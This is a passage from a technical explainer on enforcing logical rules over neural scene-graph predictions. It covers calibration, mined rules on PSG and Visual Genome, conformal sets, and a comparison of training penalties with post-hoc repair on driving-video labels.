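This rule can expose a wrong colour but does little to identify the right one. With eight colours and six objects, it permits 8 × 7⁵ = 134,456 of the 8⁶ = 262,144 possible colourings, or 51%. The geometric rules of Blocksworld are far stricter.

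Suppose a blue cube stands next to a red ball. For the ball, the base model gives red a probability close to 1, but for the cube it gives red 0.6, green 0.3 and blue 0.1. The colour rule excludes red for the cube, so the solver chooses green. It would choose blue only if another rule also excluded green.

The problem grows with the number of uncertain objects. If the true colour comes second in the base model's ranking for each of six objects, at least 63 wrong colourings are more probable than the correct one. These 63 are the combinations of first and second choices in which at least one object gets its first choice. The solver returns the correct colouring only if the rules exclude all of them.

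### Misplaced confidence

The solver compares probabilities to decide which labels to change, so their calibration also matters. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the usual definition of calibration, by which about 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, should be correct. It also notes that in safety-critical uses, a confidently wrong model is more dangerous than an uncertain one.

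Overconfidence in one network can make the solver discard a correct prediction from another. One Blocksworld rule requires every yellow object to have something to its right. Suppose that a red block stands to the right of a grey one. The colour network gives "yellow" a probability of 0.99 and "red" 0.01 for this block. The relation network gives 0.9 to the correct arrangement and 0.1 to the reverse. Two repairs are possible:

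- Keeping the position and changing the colour to red has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.
- Keeping the colour and moving the block to the left has a probability of 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099.

The solver moves the block, so the repaired graph has the wrong colour and the wrong position. Suppose labelled test images show that the colour network is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.99. With the corrected probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the option of changing the colour has a probability of 0.18 and the option of moving the block has 0.08, so the solver fixes the colour.

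The most common correction is temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score for each label before turning the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, which a developer chooses using labelled images that the network did not train on. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

Temperature scaling cannot change which label is most probable. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested it on language models answering yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures made the probabilities of one model, Gemma-31B, more accurate but corrected none of its wrong answers.

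With hard rules, using the same T for every network does not change the repair either. For any graph,

log P(graph | image) = (sum of the raw scores of the chosen values) ÷ T − constant

The constant is the same for every graph, so T changes the probabilities but not their order. In the yellow block example, a T of about 3.3 turns the colour network's odds of 99 to 1 into 4 to 1. If the relation network uses the same T, its odds of 9 to 1 become about 1.9 to 1, and the solver still moves the block. Calibration helps here only if each network has its own temperature. With soft rules, even a shared temperature can change the solver's answer, because it weakens the evidence from the image but leaves the penalties unchanged.

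Chen and colleagues did not test calibration. Azran and Keren adjusted their probabilities before applying rules to Blocksworld images, but the rules still brought no improvement. Calibration would probably have changed little for the failed CLEVR model, because it cannot move the true colour up the ranking.

### Errors that agree with one another

When errors share a cause, as in the earlier example of a blurred edge, the correct relations may be too few to override the wrong ones. Suppose five relations all bear on whether an object is to the left of a tower, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, three or more of the five are wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five are wrong exactly when the same edge is misread, they are all wrong 10% of the time.

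If every prediction shares the same error, the predictions may not contradict each other. A network that always confused left with right would describe each scene as its mirror image. "Left" would still be the inverse of "right", and all the blocks in a tower would still be on the same side of any object next to it. Only a rule that treats the two directions differently, such as the one about yellow objects, could expose the mistake.

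Van Krieken and colleagues produced a similar mix-up in an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, each either 0 or 1. They told the network only whether the two digits in each pair were different. The network learned to answer that question correctly in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, with high confidence.

The training data fit both readings equally well, so the network should ideally have split all the probability evenly between them. The independence assumption made this impossible. As with the cube and the ball behind the screen, even chances for each digit would spread the probability over all four possible pairs, including the two with equal digits, so the network could no longer predict whether the digits differ. A second network assigned a probability to each pair as a whole and, with a suitable training loss, learned to split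 the probability evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

Chen and colleagues' base models learned from labelled objects, so they were less likely to swap labels in this way. But if those labels had been ambiguous or systematically wrong, symmetrical rules would not have revealed it.

Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice, and that other models let one symbol depend directly on another. The network in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), for example, starts with all the symbols hidden and reveals them over several steps, taking into account those already revealed. It treats the symbols as independent within a step, which keeps the calculation manageable, but the sequence of steps can express dependencies. Van Krieken and colleagues report strong calibration on visual reasoning tasks, including one based on driving rules. Using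 such a model with the repair method would take more than replacing the base model, because the solver needs a separate weight for each label.

### What the solver cannot change

The solver cannot add an object that the detector missed, so it cannot make the resulting graph correct. The number of constraints should rise with every added object, but at one point in Chen and colleagues' timing tests it stayed level, which they attribute to a missed object.

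A missed object can also cause new errors. Suppose a large cube has a small block on top, and the detector misses the block. One of the rules requires every large cube to support something, so the graph breaks that rule even though it describes the cube correctly. If the base model gives "cube" a probability of 0.9 and "cylinder" 0.1, and every other change is less probable, the solver relabels the cube as a cylinder. A designer could reduce the problem by keeping doubtful detections and adding a variable for whether each detected object exists. The solver could then restore the block, but only if the detector had proposed it.

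The solver also cannot correct errors in attributes that no rule mentions. None of the four invented rules for Blocksworld refers to material, for example. When the only constraint on an attribute is that it must have exactly one value, the solver always picks the most probable value, so a block that the base model wrongly labels as metal keeps that label.

### Weak models that gain a lot

A poor base model can still gain substantially. Even when trained on only 1,000 images, the Blocksworld relation model gained more than 20 points of scene accuracy, while the failed CLEVR model gained about 1 point.

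The number of wrong graphs ranked above the true one helps explain the difference. Suppose, as a rough model, that the rules exclude each wrong graph independently with the same probability. The chance that the solver returns the true graph is then:

| Wrong graphs ranked above the true one | Rules exclude 50% of wrong graphs | Rules exclude 99.9% of wrong graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
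| 10 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

In practice, similar graphs tend to break the same rules, so the exact figures will differ. But the table shows why strong rules can correct the output of a model that ranks the true graph 100th, but not of one that ranks it below a million others. A very good model also has little to gain, because it usually ranks the true graph first already. Models in between should therefore gain the most. In the artificial tasks of Buleshnyi and colleagues, repair helped more with 400 training examples than with 80 or 16,000.

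A weak model can improve substantially if the rules supply information it lacks. *ILP CCM Tutorial NAACL10* (2010), a set of conference slides, reports tests on semantic role labelling, the task of marking who did what to whom in a sentence. A simple model that labelled each item separately scored 58.15, while two models that took neighbouring labels into account scored 66.46 and 69.14. Enforcing rules on the finished predictions raised the simple model's score to 74.49 and the other two to 71.94 and 73.91. The simple model was weak because it ignored the links between labels, which the rules then provided. The rules could not help the failed CLEVR model in this way because they contained no evidence about colour, which was what that model lacked.

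When a model is weak, labelled data are often scarce. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2012), in *Structured learning with constrained conditional models*, found that a small set of rules, about ten in their experiments, improved results significantly when there were few labelled examples. They argue that learning the same long-range links through training would require a more complex model and more examples.

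### Separate or joint training

Another option is to train all the base model's classifiers together with the rules in place, so that they learn to make predictions that are good after repair. In *Learning and Inference over Constrained Output*, Punyakanok, Roth and colleagues (2005) compared this with training each classifier separately and adding the rules afterwards. They concluded that joint training is better when the separate classifiers are hard to learn, but may need many examples before the difference shows.

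The slides give the mathematical bounds behind this conclusion. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

separate training: opt + √((d log m + log(1/δ)) ÷ m)

joint training: √((cd log m + c²d + log(1/δ)) ÷ m)

Here m is the number of training examples, d is the number of input features, and c is the number of linked decisions. The term opt is the error that would remain if the classifiers were trained separately on unlimited data, so it measures how hard the separate problems are.

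The square-root terms shrink as the number of examples grows, but opt does not. Joint training has no such permanent error in this analysis, which assumes that the right combination of classifiers and rules can fit the data perfectly. However, its square-root term is larger because it has to learn all c decisions at once. With ten features, five decisions and δ = 0.05, joint training has the lower bound above about 30,000 examples if opt is 0.1, and above about 7,000 if opt is 0.2. If opt is zero, separate training always has the lower bound. These bounds are upper limits on the error, not predictions, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact numbers.

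The slides also report that joint training did worse in one of the role labelling tests. A model trained with the rules scored 69.82 and took three times as long to train as the same type of model with the rules added afterwards, which scored 71.94.

The theory therefore suggests that joint training may help a poor base model if its classifiers are poor because the task is hard to solve piece by piece, provided there is enough data. But if they are poor because there are too few examples, joint training needs even more of them. The failed CLEVR model had too few examples, since doubling their number fixed it.

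### Abstaining when a repair is expensive

A system could restore some of the warning lost in repair by reporting how much the repair lowered each graph's probability, and it could abstain when the drop is large. The drop is easy to compute because the program already has the probabilities of both the unconstrained and the repaired graph. Chen and colleagues did not report these drops or test abstention.

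Rejecting repaired graphs would have achieved little for the failed model. All 1,308 graphs that were already consistent have a cost of zero, so even a system that rejected every repaired graph would have accepted them. Only 4.7% of the accepted graphs would have been correct, compared with 4.25% if the system had accepted everything.

Such a strict policy would also discard good repairs. For the Blocksworld relation model trained on 1,000 images, it would have rejected all 432 scenes that the solver corrected. A developer would have to find an intermediate threshold by using labelled scenes to measure how often the repaired graphs are correct at each cost. The threshold should probably depend on the number of objects, because every changed label adds to the cost and large scenes have more labels to change.

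The share of images that need repair may be a better sign of a poor base model than the size of any single repair. If a third of a model's graphs break rules known to be true, there is reason to doubt the consistent ones too, and the system could stop using the model.

### Returning several answers

Another way to show uncertainty is to return a set of possible answers. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues do this in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) for networks that predict concepts, such as two handwritten digits, and then use a rule to derive a label, such as their sum. They note that these networks can give wrong answers with high confidence even though the answers obey the rules.

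Their method uses conformal prediction to build one set of possible concepts and another of possible labels, then removes everything that has no match in the other set. Suppose the possible digit pairs are (3, 6) and (4, 6), and the possible sums are 10 and 11. The method removes (3, 6) because it adds up to 9, which is not among the sums, and removes 11 because neither pair adds up to it. Only (4, 6) and 10 remain. If the rule is true, this step never removes the correct answer. So if each original set contains the truth at least 95% of the time, both final sets contain it at least 90% of the time.

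Bortolotti and colleagues tested the method on eight image and text datasets, including some with incomplete or wrong rules, and found that it compared well with the alternatives. They also proved that the guarantee weakens only gradually as the rules become less accurate.

A poor base model would produce large sets. If the failed CLEVR model had returned five possible colours for most objects, its users would have seen that it could not recognise colours. But a better model can also produce large sets if there are many labels. Ten objects with four attributes each have 40 labels, so to cover all of them together 90% of the time, the simplest version of the method has to cover each label 99.75% of the time. Bortolotti and colleagues avoid this with a different statistical technique. Both versions need labelled examples that resemble the images the system will later process, and the guarantee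 does not hold if the new images differ.

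## Does it work on real photographs, with rules learned from data?

Chen and colleagues also ran a small study on photographs from Visual Genome, a collection of about 108,000 images in which crowd workers labelled objects and relations. They selected 4,597 test images whose labels included at least one person and at least one of the relations "behind", "above", "under" and "in". They wrote two rules. The first forbids loops of two or three objects in these relations, so two chairs cannot each be behind the other. The second requires every scene to contain a person.

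The base model was an existing network trained on Visual Genome. Chen and colleagues gave it the correct box around each object, so it only had to name the objects and the relations between them.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency rate | 64.43% | 100% |
| Strict relation recall | 33.04% | 33.15% |
| Lenient relation recall | 63.44% | 63.48% |

Repair altered the graphs of roughly 1,600 images, but recall barely changed. One likely reason is that recall counts only the labelled relations. If the base model predicts both "lamp behind sofa" and "sofa behind lamp", and the labels contain only the first, correcting the second makes the graph more accurate but leaves recall unchanged, because the model had already predicted the labelled relation. Chen and colleagues did not measure scene accuracy, because the labels leave out too many relations for an exact match to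 mean much.

The rule about people was true only because of how the images were chosen. In practice, someone would have to know that a person was present before enforcing it. The rule also does not identify which object is the person, so the solver relabels whichever object it can change with the smallest penalty. In the paper's example, it relabelled a "bed" as a "woman".

The true graphs for seven images, about 0.15% of the total, broke the loop rule, probably because of labelling mistakes. Chen and colleagues kept these images in the test to make it more realistic.

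### Mining rules from labels

Two rules cover very few of the mistakes a network can make on a photograph, and writing thousands by hand would be slow. Neau and colleagues extract rules automatically from the labels of the training images. Their main dataset is PSG (Panoptic Scene Graph), which has 56 predicates and more careful labels than Visual Genome. They look for three kinds of rule.

Spatial rules limit how the boxes around two objects can be arranged. For every labelled relation, a program records whether the boxes overlap or one contains the other, in which of eight directions the second object lies from the first, and six measurements such as the ratio of their sizes. An arrangement is forbidden for a predicate if it is rare enough among that predicate's examples. For instance, "wearing" requires the two boxes to overlap. Other rules apply to a single triple. In "person wearing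 glasses", for example, the glasses must be smaller than the person.

Functional rules limit how many subjects can share an object. For a predicate p and a limit N, the program calculates

violation rate = (objects with more than N subjects through p) ÷ (objects with at least one subject through p)

and accepts the limit if the rate is below 5%. In PSG's training labels, "feeding", "guiding" and "throwing" never have more than one subject for the same object. "Driving" has rare exceptions, with up to three drivers for one object.

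Relational rules connect one predicate with another. They include symmetry (if A is beside B, then B is beside A), inverses such as "above" and "below", and compositions, in which two relations together imply a third.

Many triples have too few examples to support a rule, so Neau and colleagues also sort the object classes into 12 groups by similarity. Examples of cars and trucks parked on roads and streets can then together support one rule. The program uses these pooled rules only to fill gaps left by the more specific ones.

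The results depend heavily on the definition of "rare enough". On PSG, the basic rules worked best with a threshold of 0.09, which means a rule could forbid an arrangement that appeared in up to 9% of the labelled examples. Forbidding only arrangements that never appeared worked less well. Neau and colleagues see the tolerance as protection against labelling errors, but some of the exceptions must be real. Many of these rules are therefore false for some photographs, even though the program enforces them as hard constraints. Wang and colleagues' theorem suggests that such a rule can still improve average accuracy if the base model's predictions break it more often than the true labels do.

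### Discarding the harmful rules

A further check applies each candidate rule to a base model's predictions on part of the data and discards those that do more harm than good, judged by the labels. This check removed over two thirds of the candidates.

| Kind of rule | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, for a whole predicate | 1,142 | 818 |
| Spatial, for a single triple | 101,453 | 28,776 |
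| Functional | 3,245 | 3,062 |
| Composition | 9 | 9 |
| Symmetry and inverse | 0 | 0 |

The paper reports a total of 105,829 candidate rules, of which 32,665 were kept, although the separate counts add up to 20 more candidates. Most of the discarded rules concerned box measurements for single triples, which are often based on only a few examples.

A rule passes this check if it brings predictions closer to the labels, so a rule that captures a habit of the annotators could pass without being true. The check also tests the rules one at a time, whereas the final program applies them together.

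*Enhancing Scene Graph Generation with Hierarchical Relationships and Commonsense Knowledge* describes another approach, which uses a language model to find and remove nonsensical predicted relations. Neau and colleagues object that language models also make mistakes, such as classifying "window on bus" as physically impossible. Mined rules can be wrong too, but a person can read them and see which one caused a change.

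### Choosing the relations

The answer set program combines the mined rules with the boxes and the base model's scores for one image. One of its central rules, put into words, is:

*A relation is infeasible if its predicate is P, the boxes of its subject and object lie in arrangement T, and the mined rules forbid P in arrangement T.*

The program keeps the highest-scoring feasible predicate for each pair of objects. If the rules exclude all the base model's candidates, it uses a separate list based on the objects' positions. The object labels stay fixed, so this program could not have changed a label from "bed" to "woman".

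One PSG photograph shows a bottle and a cake whose bounding boxes partly overlap. The rules exclude 20 relations between them, including "bottle riding cake" and "cake kicking bottle". The base model's top prediction in both directions is "beside", which the rules allow, so the program leaves the graph unchanged.

### Results on three datasets

Neau and colleagues mainly report F1@K, which combines two kinds of recall. Recall@K (R@K) is the share of an image's labelled relations that appear among the K highest-scoring predictions. Mean recall@K (mR@K) calculates this separately for each predicate and averages the results, so a rare predicate such as "feeding" counts as much as "on". The combined measure is

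F1@K = 2 × R@K × mR@K ÷ (R@K + mR@K)

REACT++, a fast scene graph network and the main base model, scored 37.25% R@50 and 25.39% mR@50 on PSG, which gives an F1@50 of 30.20. The F1@K figures in the table are averages over K = 20, 50 and 100, with the pooled rules included.

| Dataset | Share of relations changed | F1@K | Relations that break a mined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSG | 18.2% | 29.59 → 30.74 | 11.56% → 0.95% |
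| IndoorVG | 29.6% | 25.29 → 26.15 | 8.50% → 0.67% |
| VG150 | 26.7% | 17.63 → 18.49 | 12.44% → 0.93% |

VG150 is the version of Visual Genome that Xu and colleagues used, and IndoorVG covers indoor scenes. On all three datasets, the program changed a large share of the relations, but the gain was only about one point.

The large drop in rule-breaking relations is expected, since the program enforces the same rules that the measure checks. Some violations remain, so the result falls short of the guarantee that Chen and colleagues provide.

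The rules helped somewhat with triples that never occurred in PSG's training labels, raising recall@100 from 4.31% to 5.21%. A rule about how "holding" looks in general can apply to a pair of objects even if the base model was never trained on that pair in that relation.

Neau and colleagues also applied the basic rules to two older kinds of network on PSG. F1@K rose by 0.35 points for Motifs, which passes context from object to object in sequence, and by about 0.4 for Transformer, which compares all objects at once. The same rules raised it by 0.84 for REACT++. They say the weaker models gained less because their lower-quality predictions left "less room for improvement". Weaker models make more errors, but the program can usually only replace a predicate with the base model's next feasible choice, which is less likely to be right when the model is weaker. The rules may also suit REACT++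 better because the check that selected them used its predictions.

### Most changes cannot be scored

A breakdown by rule type shows that little of what the program does affects the score. On PSG, whenever a rule applied to a pair whose predicate changed, Neau and colleagues compared the old and new predicates with the labels.

| Kind of rule | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
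| Overlap and containment | 176 | 181 | 77,224 |
| Direction | 34 | 40 | 35,781 |
| Box measurements | 378 | 285 | 104,665 |
| Functional | 97 | 60 | 30,834 |
| Total | 685 | 566 | 248,504 |

These are counts of rule applications, and several rules can apply to the same pair. The program changed 94,228 pairs in all. Even so, the rules helped only slightly more often than they hurt, and over 99% of the applications replaced one answer scored as wrong with another.

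The overlap and containment rules slightly worsened the results, even though each had passed the check. Removing them from the full set raised F1@K by 0.49 points, while removing the box measurement rules lowered it by 0.56. The two kinds of rule partly duplicate each other, which testing one rule at a time cannot detect.

"Wrong" in this table usually means "unlabelled". The program changed about 43 pairs per image, but PSG labels only about six relations per image. *ReLIC-SGG* (Hosseini, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cup on a table, where the annotator may write "on" and omit "resting on", "supported by" and "above", which are just as true.

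*RelateAnything* (Neau, 2026), by the rule-mining study's lead author, shows the scale of the problem. It describes a network that scores relations between any marked regions of an image. At one setting, a version of this network predicted 39,516 relations on PSG's test images. Of these, 11.1% matched a label, 10.6% gave a labelled pair a different predicate, and 78.3% concerned pairs that nobody had labelled in either direction.

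On Haystack, a test set in which annotators also marked relations as false, the same predictions had an average precision of 0.56 when only human-checked cases counted, but 0.035 when every unlabelled relation counted as false. The 248,504 "wrong to wrong" applications could therefore include many real corrections, many new errors, or both. Finding out would require people to check a sample of the changed relations.

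A model can also raise its recall by matching annotators' habits. Neau built a lookup table that returned the most common predicate for each pair of object classes without using the image. Given the true object names, the table chose the labelled predicate for 50.9% of PSG's labelled pairs, while RelateAnything, which received no names, did so for 43.3%. When every predicate counted equally, RelateAnything scored 31.6% and the table 20.7%. So a rule that pushes predictions towards common labels can raise recall without improving the description of the scene.

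### The train and the cup

Two photographs show how scoring against the labels can miss a good change or a bad rule. In the first, the base model had predicted eight drivers for the same train, and the program changed the surplus relations to more plausible ones such as "sitting on". The labels did not include "sitting on", so this sensible correction did not improve the score.

In the second example, a person was holding a cup, and the base model correctly predicted this. The mined rule for "holding" requires the two boxes to overlap, but the person's box was too small and left out the hand, so the program removed a true relation. Neau and colleagues call this "a correct decision given the annotation", since the program applied the rule to the box as drawn. For someone using the graph, it is an error.

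### Rules that the labels hide

The program found no symmetry or inverse rules, although these are among the safest rules for scene graphs and accounted for much of the benefit on Blocksworld. It needs many pairs labelled in both directions to discover that "above" is the inverse of "below", but an annotator who has written "lamp above table" has little reason to add "table below lamp".

*Tackling the Challenges in Scene Graph Generation with Local-to-Global Interactions* (2021) reports that only 11,683 of Visual Genome's 108,073 images contain any pair labelled in both directions. Those images contain 31,660 such relations, of which 2,116 use the same predicate both ways. The full dataset has about 2.3 million relations. The miner accepts a symmetry or inverse rule only if the reverse relation appears in at least 80% of cases, so the missing reverse labels make such rules look false.

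One remedy is to add the missing labels automatically. *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation via Rich and Fair Semantic Extraction* (2020) did this for pairs such as "above" and "under", and its network then captured inverse relations significantly better than an earlier one. But whoever adds the labels must already know the rule, and could just as well give it to the solver. Rules could also be mined from scenes with complete labels. *CoPa-SG* (2025) generates such labels from 3D computer models, though rules about everyday objects learned this way would still have to hold in real photographs.

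The same gap affects testing. If a solver correctly adds "table below lamp" to a graph that contains "lamp above table", recall stays the same because the new relation has no label. Neau and colleagues therefore call for measures that give credit for relations that follow logically from the labelled ones.

### Do current systems supply usable probabilities?

The solver needs a probability for every relation it might add or remove. Traditional scene graph networks provide these scores, but many newer systems use a vision-language model that writes the graph as text. *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that untrained models often failed to produce a usable graph, and that training cut a small model's failure rate from 72.42% to 0.10%. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026) presents a model trained to write short graphs containing only well-supported relations. Neither model's output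 includes probabilities for the relations it omits.

General-purpose models also omit many pairs of related objects. When Neau gave four open models the correct regions in PSG images, they named only 23% to 36% of the labelled pairs. A program can instead query the model about one pair at a time, as *Open World Scene Graph Generation using Vision Language Models* (2025) proposes, but an image with 19 objects then needs up to 342 queries.

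The probabilities of the words "yes" and "no" can then serve as the probability of a relation. Azran and Keren used GPT-4.1 this way. Access to these probabilities has become less certain. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, requesting them from reasoning models returned an error saying they were not supported. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that the probabilities came back empty when the model had to answer in a fixed format. Anyone who runs an open model can still read its probabilities directly.

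Asking a model to state its confidence in words is a poor substitute. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the reasoning before it. Varying parts of that reasoning left the model's confidence in what it saw almost unchanged in roughly 64% to 73% of cases, and in 70% to 79% after training meant to improve calibration.

A separate program can also estimate how far to trust each answer. *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) does this for two older models, adding about 87 milliseconds per image, and keeps only relations whose confidence exceeds a threshold. This is enough to remove doubtful relations, but to replace one, a solver also needs the probability of each alternative. A single confidence value provides that only when there are two options.

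RelateAnything comes closest to what the method requires. It is a small network that takes 20 milliseconds per image and can score any predicate a user supplies. Its raw scores were overconfident, but a two-parameter adjustment reduced the average gap between score and observed frequency from 0.176 to 0.004.

That result used the labels as the truth, so the adjusted score estimates how likely an annotator is to write a relation down, whereas a solver needs the probability that the relation is true. Annotators label so few pairs that most scores adjusted this way are close to zero, and the solver would reject nearly every relation, as it rejected "left" for the cylinder and the cube. The released version of RelateAnything avoids this by using relations that people had judged true or false. Its scores are somewhat low. At the chosen threshold, they imply that 77% of the predicted relations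 are true, whereas people judged 90% to be true.

Well-calibrated scores can still be uninformative. Neau tested the network on SpatialSense, a set of true and false spatial statements that people chose for their difficulty. A true statement scored higher than a false one only 60% of the time for "above" and 64% for "to the left of", compared with 50% for guessing. With scores like these, a solver could make the two directions agree and still often put the wrong object on top.

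## Is it better to train the rules into the network?

Training a network with the rules can make it more accurate, especially when labelled examples are scarce, but it does not guarantee consistent predictions. A guarantee still requires applying the rules each time the network is used.

There are three ways to apply a rule to a network's predictions. A training penalty adds a term to the loss function that grows when the network breaks the rule. A constraint layer is a final stage of the network that adjusts the output to fit the rule, both in training and in use. Repair corrects the finished output without changing the network.

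| Where the rule goes | Guarantee for new inputs | What a new rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | None | Training the network again |
| Constraint layer | The rules hold, if the layer supports that kind of rule and a solution exists | Changing the layer, and usually more training |
| Repair | The rules hold if a solution exists | Changing the solver's list of rules |

In *T-ILR*, Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2025) likewise divide training-based methods into penalties, which typically stop acting once training ends, and layers, which continue to apply the rules. Training only on examples that obey the rules does not guarantee that predictions will obey them either, as Chen and colleagues' Blocksworld experiments showed.

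### Turning a rule into a penalty

A definite set of labels either obeys a rule or breaks it, but training needs a quantity that changes gradually with the network's scores. Fuzzy logic provides one by giving each rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1. If a statement has degree a, its negation has degree 1 − a. Several formulas exist for the degree of an "or" statement.

*Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives an example in which a network scores the same object 0.9 for both "moving" and "stopped". Each part of the rule "not moving, or not stopped" is then true to degree 0.1.

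| Version of fuzzy logic | Degree of "a or b" | Degree of the rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the larger of a and b | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b, but at most 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Product | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, added such penalties to the loss of networks that analyse driving videos:

training loss = usual loss + α × Σ (1 − degree of truth of each rule)

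The weight α sets how much the rules count compared with the labels.

In fuzzy logic, two equivalent ways of writing a rule can give different penalties. In the product version, a statement a with degree 0.5 gets degree 0.75 if it is written as "a or a". The semantic loss avoids this problem. It is −log q, where q is the total probability that the network gives to answers that obey the rule. In the example, if the two scores are independent probabilities, q = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 and the loss is 1.66.

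Calculating q exactly can take too long when the rules link many labels. In *GLUECons*, Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues (2023) tested a version that draws random sets of labels from the network's probabilities and checks which ones obey the rule. This version works for any rule that a program can check, including rules that are hard to write as linear inequalities for a solver. They also tested the primal-dual method, which gives each rule its own weight and raises that weight while the network keeps breaking the rule.

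Penalties can also take up a lot of memory. A video detector may consider 67,000 candidate boxes per frame, and the standard way of computing the fuzzy penalty compares every box with every rule and every label. Stoian and colleagues could include at most 40 of their 243 rules this way on a graphics processor with 24 GiB of memory. They fitted in all 243 by skipping the labels that do not appear in each rule.

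### A smaller gap and an added bias

Wang and colleagues analysed what a penalty does to learning. In their setting, training looks for the model with the lowest value of

R(model) + ρ × V(model)

The risk R is the average probability that the model gives to wrong answers, V is its violation rate, and ρ is the weight of the penalty.

The penalty helps by narrowing the choice of models. If at least one available model never breaks the rule, the model with the lowest penalised score has a violation rate of at most 1/ρ. With ρ = 20, for example, only models with a violation rate of 5% or less can be chosen. With fewer candidates, it is less likely that one of them fits the training examples by luck. This reduces the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. Measuring violations requires no labels, so unlabelled images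 can help reduce this gap.

The disadvantage is that training can favour a model that follows the rule over one that is more accurate. This bias can arise even if the rule has no exceptions. Suppose training can produce only two models. Model A gives wrong answers a total probability of 0.10, half of it to answers that break the rule. Model B gives wrong answers a total probability of 0.12, none of it to answers that break the rule. If ρ is above 0.4, model B has the lower penalised score, although it is less accurate. Wang and colleagues prove that the added risk is at most ρ times the difference between the violation rate of the most accurate model and the lowest violation rate available. There is no bias if the most accurate model also has the lowest violation rate, which is more likely with a flexible network and a rule that has few exceptions.

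With repair, model A is the better choice. If its probabilities are the same for every image, excluding the rule-breaking answers raises the probability of the true answer from 0.90 to 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, while model B's stays at 0.88. A penalty steers training away from models with many violations, but repair may improve those models most.

The two methods can therefore work against each other. Suppose 1% of true answers break a rule, and some available model never breaks it. A penalty with ρ = 100 keeps the model's violation rate at or below 1%. The model then breaks the rule no more often than the true answers do, so penalising rule-breaking answers again after training cannot reduce the average cross-entropy loss.

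### Six networks and 243 traffic rules

In 2022, Giunchiglia and colleagues made the most direct comparison of penalties and repair. They used 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long, in which annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights. The 41 possible labels for each box are 10 agents (such as "cyclist"), 19 actions and 12 locations.

The researchers wrote 243 rules for these labels. Of these, 214 forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green for the same traffic light. Another 27 require a label to appear with at least one of several others. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The remaining two require every box to have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. Together, the rules allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

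Every labelled box in the dataset obeys all 243 rules, because the researchers discarded any rule with an exception. They had to leave out the rule that nothing moves both towards and away from the camera, since some boxes wrongly had both labels. They also left out norms such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings".

They then trained six video networks based on designs from 2017 to 2019. More than 90% of each network's predictions broke at least one rule. The networks score each label separately and predict every label that scores above a threshold chosen by the user, so this figure depends partly on the threshold. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) notes that users often choose 0.5.

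Suppose the network scores a box 0.45 for "cyclist", 0.40 for "motorbike" and almost nothing for the other agents. At a threshold of 0.5 the box has no agent, which breaks the rule that requires one. At 0.3 it has both, which breaks the rule that they can't occur together. Only a threshold between 0.40 and 0.45 gives a consistent answer, and another box may need a different threshold. At a threshold of 0, the network predicts all 41 labels and breaks all 214 exclusion rules. At a threshold of 1, it predicts no labels and breaks the two rules that require an agent and a location.

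Just over 90% of predictions were inconsistent at a threshold of 0.1, the lowest share at any threshold, and this rose to 99% at 0.9. Most predictions broke about two rules. Both findings suggest that many violations were missing agents and locations rather than contradictory labels. But all six networks also labelled some traffic lights both red and green.

### Penalty only, repair only and both

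Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three ways to repair these predictions. Each uses a MaxSAT solver, which took around a millisecond at most, but they differ in the cost of changing a label:

- Every change costs the same, so the solver changes as few labels as possible.
- The cost is the network's average precision for that label, a measure of how reliably it predicts the label in general.
- The cost is the average precision multiplied by the network's confidence in this particular prediction.

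None of these methods computes the most probable repair described in earlier sections. Suppose a traffic light scores 0.9 for red and 0.6 for green, and the network's average precision is 0.5 for red and 0.8 for green. In the third method, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for removing "red" and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for removing "green", so the solver removes "red". The most probable repair uses log(p / (1 − p)) as the penalty, where p is the score. This is 2.20 for red and 0.41 for green, so it removes "green".

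The accuracy measure is frame mean average precision (f-mAP). For each label, a program ranks the predicted boxes by score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with a true box that has the label. Average precision is the share of correct boxes, averaged over successive points in the ranking, and f-mAP is its mean over all labels. At "overlap 0.5", the area that the predicted and true boxes share must be at least half of the area they cover together. Two boxes of the same size meet this standard if one is shifted sideways from the other by no more than a third of its width.

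The following results are for the Łukasiewicz penalty and the third repair method at overlap 0.5. RCGRU was the most accurate of the six networks.

| | RCGRU | Average of the six networks |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 30.78 | 29.57 |
| Penalty only | 31.78 | 30.25 |
| Repair only | 30.78 | 29.64 |
| Both | 31.81 | 30.35 |

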